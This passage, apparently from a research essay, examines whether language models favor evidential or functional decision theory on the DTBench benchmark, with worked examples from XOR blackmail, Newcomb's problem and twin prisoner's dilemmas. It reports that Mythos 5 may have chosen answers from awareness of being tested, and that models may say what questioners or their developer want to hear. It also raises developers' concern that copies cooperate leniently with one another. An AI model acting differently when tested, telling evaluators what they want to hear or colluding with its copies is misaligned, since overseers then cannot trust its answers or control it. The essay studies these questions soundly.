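Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions, so the sorting relies on the model's own conclusions. A model already inclined to refuse a blackmailer might have concluded that FDT supports refusing. The 102 transcripts are also only those in which Mythos 5 brought FDT into its reasoning, and it may follow the theory less often in other cases. Anthropic suggests only that the models' behavior may be better described as a trend toward FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the test.

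### The $100 million letter

One transcript concerns the scandal version of XOR blackmail. Among agents who receive the letter, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, as it did in the termite version.

FDT compares the two policies as they stand before any letter arrives. Let *s* be the probability of a scandal. Agents disposed to pay lose $150 million when there is a scandal, since no letter arrives in that case, and $100 million when there isn't one, because they get the letter and pay. Agents disposed to refuse lose $150 million when there is a scandal and nothing otherwise. In millions of dollars, the average losses are:

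- disposed to pay: 150*s* + 100(1 − *s*)
- disposed to refuse: 150*s*

Refusing is better by an average of $100(1 − *s*) million, so it wins unless a scandal is certain. If *s* is 10%, agents disposed to pay lose $105 million on average and those disposed to refuse lose $15 million. In the termite version, with the same 10% risk, refusing was better by only $900 out of an average loss of about $100,000. With the new amounts, comparing policies favors refusing much more strongly, and someone who already has the letter has a much weaker case for paying.

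Mythos 5 answered that the agent should not pay. It set out EDT's reasoning correctly but rejected it as "managing the news". It noted that an agent disposed to refuse gets letters only when there is a scandal, which minimizes the total expected loss.

This looks like a model applying FDT, but Mythos 5 may instead have chosen the answer it thought was expected. The question introduced the case as a problem from the literature. The model identified it as XOR blackmail, named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they argue for refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was no. It seems to have looked for a correct answer, although the question was supposed to have none. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's choice may partly reflect awareness of being tested.

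A better test would present the same choice without any sign that it came from a paper. For instance, a model managing a company's accounts could receive such a letter during other work, along with a record of the sender's past letters. If the model refused, it would show more than knowledge of the literature.

### The benchmark authors' reply

The DTBench team accepts much of the objection. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, they agree that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost every question, so Anthropic's chart fits a trend toward either theory about equally well. But they deny that the test gives credit for refusing to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Because defenders of EDT usually deny that their theory recommends refusing in realistic versions of the problem, the team included very few questions like it and did not assume that EDT recommends refusing.

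The questions that do separate the theories mostly depend on whether an agent is updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received the evidence in front of it, while an updateful agent uses everything it now knows. Examples include XOR blackmail, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expected the agent to pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. After tails, an updateful agent sees only a loss of $100 and refuses.

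The updateless version of EDT picks the policy that would have been the best news beforehand. Like FDT, it refuses to pay the blackmailer but pays the driver and the coin-tosser. The 10 cases in which Mythos 5 sided with FDT against EDT may therefore reflect only a preference for updatelessness, and no view on whether correlations should count only when they depend on the agent's algorithm. One of the benchmark's authors knows of no case in which FDT and updateless EDT very clearly differ, and thinks people on LessWrong often exaggerate the difference.

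Cooper also sorted the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Leaving aside 16 confounded ones, there were 17:

| What the theories recommend | Questions |
|---|---|
| EDT, updateless EDT and FDT agree | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT differs from updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| EDT and FDT differ because the question names EDT | 1 |

This count fits poorly with the theory that Opus 4.7 was following FDT all along. FDT and EDT agree on 13 of the 17 questions where Opus 4.7 departed from EDT, so FDT could explain at most four of the departures, and only two clearly fit. In one of the 13, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, which neither FDT nor EDT with the tickle defense recommends. The informal test found that major models choose to smoke when the problem is presented under its usual name, so some of them may be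 better at recalling the standard answer than at applying the reasoning behind it.

Most of Opus 4.7's departures from EDT therefore look like inconsistency or some remaining sympathy for CDT. The models could still be moving toward FDT while making exceptions. Cooper thinks Anthropic's chart probably included the 16 confounded questions, which would make Anthropic's models look less sympathetic to EDT than they are.

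Questions that name the theories are also hard to score. A supporter of FDT asked whether they agree more with EDT or CDT could reasonably pick either. FDT's recommendations are closer to those of EDT with the tickle defense, but its method of comparing acts is closer to CDT's.

When researchers let models name any theory, the answers are much more uniform. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 attempts. Fable often added that it favors the broader family of theories popular on LessWrong. Since OpenAI's model gave the same answer, the preference isn't peculiar to Anthropic's training. But both companies' models have learned from many of the same texts, and naming a theory is easier than applying it to 130 problems.

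One reader of *Opus 4.7 Part 1* offered $256, or twice that to a charity, to anyone who would add FDT labels to the benchmark. The researchers replied that new labels would not help much without new questions. They tentatively plan to add problems that measure updatelessness separately from the choice between EDT and CDT. They are unlikely to add problems that distinguish FDT from updateless EDT, because it is hard to write ones where everyone would agree that the two differ.

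For some purposes the distinction hardly matters. EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with an exact copy, so a developer who worries that copies will be lenient with one another has the same reason to worry about either. The distinction matters more for agreements, because an updateful EDT agent might break a promise once it had received what it wanted, as it would break its promise to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

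### Later system cards

Anthropic last published decision-theory measurements in the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have no section on decision theory. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card under 37 headings, none of them about decision theory. That review concentrates on what was new, so it is only weak evidence that Anthropic left the evaluation out again.

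The Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards would have been a good place to report agreement with EDT or FDT. Anthropic rated Opus 5 its most aligned model up to then on an automated audit of behavior. Less than six weeks later it released Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, which did slightly worse on the same audit. If agreement with EDT or FDT had kept rising from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1, it would have risen with capability while Anthropic's main measure of alignment fell slightly. One pair of models could not have settled whether the attitude behaves like a skill or a value, but the comparison would have been useful because capability and alignment have usually improved together across Anthropic's releases.

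## Rival explanations of the link between competence and preference

Across all companies, models that are more competent at decision theory favor EDT more often, with a correlation of 0.8. If greater competence leads models to reject CDT because it is mistaken, decision rules generalize like capabilities. Readers drew opposite conclusions from DTBench's posted results for Anthropic's models. One took the trend as proof that the values of released models can drift as a side effect of training for capability, arguing that it is hard to believe every company trained for EDT on purpose. Another replied that CDT is objectively wrong, so a model that moves away from it is only becoming less confused.

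Both readers assume that the models' opinions changed because the models became more capable. Several other things could produce the same correlation.

### Better reasoning

If better reasoning explains the link, models from different companies should shift their preferences in the same direction as they improve, and so should a single model when it gets longer to think. Both have roughly happened. The preference should also respond sensibly when the details of a problem change, because a model that understands why a rule is right can tell what the rule recommends in a new case.

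An informal survey in early 2026, the same one in which the major models chose to smoke in the smoking lesion, is a small test of this. The survey's author asked seven models from American and Chinese companies, among them Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. The author then asked whether they would change their answer if the big prize were $1,001 instead of $1 million. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected winnings become:

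- box B alone: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT and FDT now recommend taking both boxes, as CDT already did. Taking one box is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%.

Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok calculated roughly the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends on those numbers. Claude also stayed with one box, but said that the size of the prize had been part of one-boxing's appeal. A model that had reasoned its way to EDT would have acted on the figures. Grok seems to have learned that one-boxing is the right answer to Newcomb's problem, but not the conditions that make it right.

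The survey is weak evidence either way. Its author asked each model only a few times, and the models' stated confidence varied between attempts. The word "personal" may have influenced the answers, and Qwen3-Max refused to give a personal answer when asked again. Two of the models ran in the author's own account, which might have stored preferences, although anonymous attempts gave about the same results. Newer models may also handle the $1,001 version better.

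### A fixed leaning, carried out more accurately

Perhaps all models prefer EDT equally, and the more competent ones are just better at identifying the EDT answer. Suppose every model gives that answer when it can identify it and otherwise guesses between two options. A model that can identify it in 20% of cases will give it 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, and one that can identify it in 90% of cases will give it 95% of the time. Agreement with EDT would then rise with competence even though all the models had the same preference.

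DTBench tested this explanation with a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an answer depends on several things at once. Using scenarios that have both competence and attitude questions, the regression predicted whether a model's answer would agree with EDT from how well the model understood the scenario and how competent it was overall. If the leaning were fixed, overall competence should not improve the prediction once the model's understanding of the scenario is known, but it did.

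For example, two models might both answer every competence question about a blackmail case correctly, while one scores 95% on the whole benchmark and the other 70%. If models simply had a fixed leaning, there would be no reason to expect these two to disagree about whether to pay. But the regression implies that the higher-scoring model would tend to side with EDT more often.

This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. If a scenario has only a few competence questions, a model can pass them by luck. A model that guesses on two yes-or-no questions gets both right a quarter of the time. Among models with a perfect score on a scenario, those with a higher overall score are more likely to have understood it, so overall competence could still predict attitudes even if the leaning were fixed.

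A fixed leaning would also have to come from somewhere, and the obvious candidate is the text that models learn from.

### What the training text favors

If the link comes from training text, models should talk about Newcomb's problem the way people who favor one-boxing do. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a survey from June 2025, asked models with web search turned off whether they would take one box or two, and they all chose one. A commenter noticed that some of them called the predictor "Omega" and framed the question as CDT against EDT, as people on the forum LessWrong do but most philosophers would not.

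*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* agrees, but calls it surprising that none of the models mentioned FDT or its relatives, the theories LessWrong is best known for. By 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol named FDT every time researchers asked which theory they preferred. Models may have picked up the forum's conclusion, one-boxing, before its theory.

The training text does not all favor the same choice. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a survey of professional philosophers, 47% of philosophers of language favored two boxes and 25% favored one. Among general philosophers of science, the figures were 51% and 26%. Training text would explain the models' preference only if the forum's writing influenced them more than the philosophers' writing did.

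The link between competence and preference might come from how people write about decision theory. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that almost every LessWrong post on decision theory had either argued for one-boxing or assumed it. A commenter on the 2025 survey added that when people on the forum say that CDT takes both boxes, they mean it as a criticism of CDT. A model trained on such posts would learn from the same sentences what CDT recommends and that the recommendation is a fault. Models that absorbed more of this text would then score higher on competence and side less with CDT, without having to reason their way from one to the other.

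Models also agree with one another on subjects that have nothing to do with predictors. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers survey and found that they often agreed where philosophers were divided. They tended to favor vegetarianism or veganism, and their opinions fitted what Freeborn calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist" clusters. Freeborn suggests training data and system prompts as possible causes. Better reasoning about decision theory would be a more plausible explanation if models had converged only on that subject, but agreement on so many disputed questions looks more like a result of shared training.

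A direct test would be expensive. Developers could remove everything about Newcomb-like problems from a model's training text, teach it the definitions of the theories from a neutral textbook, and see which theory it came to prefer as it improved.

### Copying between models

Companies sometimes train one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. One reader of the DTBench results wondered whether Anthropic trains on LessWrong while other companies, especially Chinese ones, train on Claude's outputs. If so, those companies' models would inherit Claude's opinions along with its skills.

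If other developers' models copy Claude, they should also share its quirks on unrelated subjects, and their opinions should change some time after Claude's do. The published correlations aren't enough to tell whether such copying explains the link. The overall correlation hardly falls when Anthropic's models are left out, but models that copy Claude would show the same trend. The correlation is weaker among OpenAI's models, which could mean that OpenAI copies less, or may not mean much.

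Copying can't explain why Claude itself moved toward EDT. But it makes agreement between different companies' models weaker evidence, since ten models that learned from Claude don't provide ten independent assessments of CDT.

### Saying what is expected

A more capable model is better at predicting which answer the questioner hopes to hear. If models give the answers they predict people will approve of, their answers should change when the question suggests a different audience.

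Something similar happened on PhilBench, a set of philosophical questions that another reader of the DTBench results tried on a range of models in 2026. With the default wording, Anthropic's Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem. When the prompt told it to ignore philosophers' consensus and think about its own position, it took only one. The instruction made a big difference even for the most capable models.

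Fable 5 gets 98% of DTBench's competence questions right, so it presumably understood the problem under both wordings. It deferred to philosophers more under one wording than the other, and that deference pushed it toward CDT. This is a problem for the view that models favor EDT only to please people, because the answer that pleases depends on which people the model has in mind.

The instruction may also have worked as a hint, since someone who tells a model to ignore the philosophers probably wants a different answer from theirs. A prompt that told the model to ignore both philosophers and LessWrong would not give that hint. If Fable still took one box under that prompt, that would be better evidence that one-boxing is its own view.

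Another suggested explanation is that Claude models predict what Anthropic wants. As its creator said, PhilBench doesn't test this, because its instruction mentions philosophers and not Anthropic. Newer models could have been trained on Anthropic's system cards, which report that better models favor EDT, and this might make them more likely to favor it too.

### Whether understanding is a reason to agree

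In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky proposed that the better people understand a sound rule of choice, the more readily they should accept it. Agreement that rises with understanding therefore counts in the rule's favor, but the rule itself may be at fault if people keep breaking it after they understand it.

Slovic and Tversky applied this to the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any event that would give the same result whichever option they chose. They showed each of 29 people an argument against their choice and let them choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. In a later experiment, 147 people were paid according to their choices, and 60 broke the principle before reading an argument, compared with 61 afterward.

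Keith Stanovich and Richard West predicted that if a rule is right, people with more cognitive ability should follow it more often. They gave 150 students a description of a politically active woman named Linda and asked how probable various statements about her were. 121 students rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", though the first can't be more probable than the second. Their average score on the SAT, a college admission test, was 82 points lower than that of the 29 who avoided the mistake.

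The principle can also give odd results. Stanovich and West asked students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test would flag one sick person and about 50 healthy ones, so someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of being sick. Yet the students who put the chance above 90% had more cognitive ability than those who put it below 10%, so the principle, taken alone, would count against the standard calculation.

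DTBench seems well suited to this principle, because it measures understanding and acceptance separately. Among models, the two rise together, which counts in favor of EDT or one of its relatives. Among people, the same principle seems to favor CDT. According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, philosophy undergraduates with an opinion on Newcomb's problem divide about evenly, and philosophical training is associated with a shift toward two-boxing. Decision theorists, who should understand the problem best, are more likely to favor two-boxing than other philosophers are.

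Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show which explanation is right. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports that result from a laboratory experiment. But if the other player is a stranger whose choice is independent of one's own, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting, so more intelligent people may simply have understood the game better. The experiment could have provided evidence about the dispute between the theories only if the players had expected their opponents to think as they did.

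In the discussion of the 2025 survey, one commenter said that the decision theorists preferred two-boxing because they had been taught that it was the rational choice. This is probably partly true, but the same explanation works for the models, which learned about the problem from people who favor one-boxing. In both groups, those who know the most decision theory have also spent the most time with teachers who hold a particular view.

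The inference fails for language models because it relies on people understanding a rule and then judging it more or less independently. If twenty models learned from the same essays, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to twenty. Comparing a model's quick answers with its slow ones avoids the problem of different training, but the model still draws on what it remembers of those essays when it thinks for longer.

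### What models do when told they are similar

A model's answer to an attitude question may also be a poor guide to its behavior. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested behavior more directly in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and recorded ten choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

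| Models | Cooperation as similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | from never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | from never to always, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | up to 70% at a similarity of 80%, then back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | never |
| GPT-4o | a mixture at every level, rising slowly |

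The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at a similarity between 60% and 80%, which is roughly where an EDT agent should switch. The exact point depends on what the score means. Suppose a similarity of *b* means that the other player cooperates with probability *b* if the model cooperates, and always defects if the model defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1 on average, which beats the 0 from mutual defection when *b* is above 50%. If *b* is instead the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the model, whether the model cooperates or defects, the threshold is 75%.

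The models' written reasoning suggests that they weren't just being nice. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Every model treated maximizing its own payoff as important, and concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning contained the superrational argument that similar players will choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, and defected even at 100% similarity, as CDT recommends.

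But many of the models also responded to irrelevant similarity. In another experiment, the researchers told five models which test the similarity score came from. One supposed test compared random coin tosses, and another compared die rolls. A match between coin tosses is no evidence of how the other player will choose, so neither EDT nor FDT gives any reason to cooperate because of it. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized these scores as noise, and at a score of 100% one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

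Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. Claude's strange drop in cooperation at high similarity disappeared when the prompt named a test as the source of the score.

So a choice that looks evidential can come from a poor estimate of correlation. The same weakness appeared when models judged similarity for themselves. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models' answers differed so much that a score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. When they read one another's answers and reasoning instead, they rated themselves as highly similar and cooperated much more. An EDT agent that overestimates similarity in this way will cooperate with players who are about to defect.

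The experiment doesn't show whether more competent models act more evidentially. It included no measure of competence in decision theory to compare with the choices, and several of the models were small, inexpensive versions. The points were worth nothing outside the game. With ten choices at each level, a cooperation rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Consistent with Anthropic's results on longer thinking, models at higher reasoning effort behaved more like agents who treat similarity as the chance that the other player will make the same choice.

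### Why reinforcement learning has not produced CDT

Models increasingly reject CDT, even though companies have been doing more reinforcement learning with each generation. Reinforcement learning theory would predict a different trend. Bell and colleagues' theorem and Mallen's argument about reward-seekers both suggest that common kinds of training favor the choices CDT recommends when an agent faces copies or predictors. In the Kimi experiment, such training changed a real model's opinions.

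The simplest explanation is that very little of this training penalizes a model for cooperating with its copies. Most of it consists of tasks such as mathematics and programming, where all three theories recommend the same acts. A model could go through an enormous amount of it and still hold whatever opinion it had picked up from its training text.

Training with several agents might push models weakly toward CDT, as *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* suggests, or it might push them toward EDT. One reader of the DTBench results thought such training was the most likely cause of the trend toward EDT, but noted that most of the examples they knew of aren't adversarial. Even a CDT agent cooperates with its copies when they share a reward, but a model trained this way might learn a general habit of trusting its copies and then give the EDT answer to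 questions about them. This could explain why models cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but it hardly explains why they take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Theory and observation may also be compatible. The theory is about which acts earn reward, while DTBench's attitude questions measure what models recommend. A model could learn to defect against its copies and still recommend EDT, either because it follows EDT and takes the probabilities of its own actions as known, or because graders reward it for arguing well for one-boxing.

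These explanations lead to different predictions. If models reject CDT only because they have had little training against copies, their opinions should shift back toward it once developers train large numbers of competing agents. This might not take much training, since Kimi's came to only 35,840 attempts. If models reject CDT because they understand it, more competition should teach them to defect in competitive games without changing their opinions about Newcomb's problem. Kimi's opinions did move toward CDT, but only part of the way, and Kimi was not among the models that do best on DTBench's competence questions.

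Companies could look for the effect in their own models by giving DTBench's attitude questions to versions saved before and after each stage of training. A shift toward EDT during pretraining would suggest that the model absorbed the preference from the text. The same shift during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would be harder to explain without better reasoning, because those tasks contain few opinions about decision theory.
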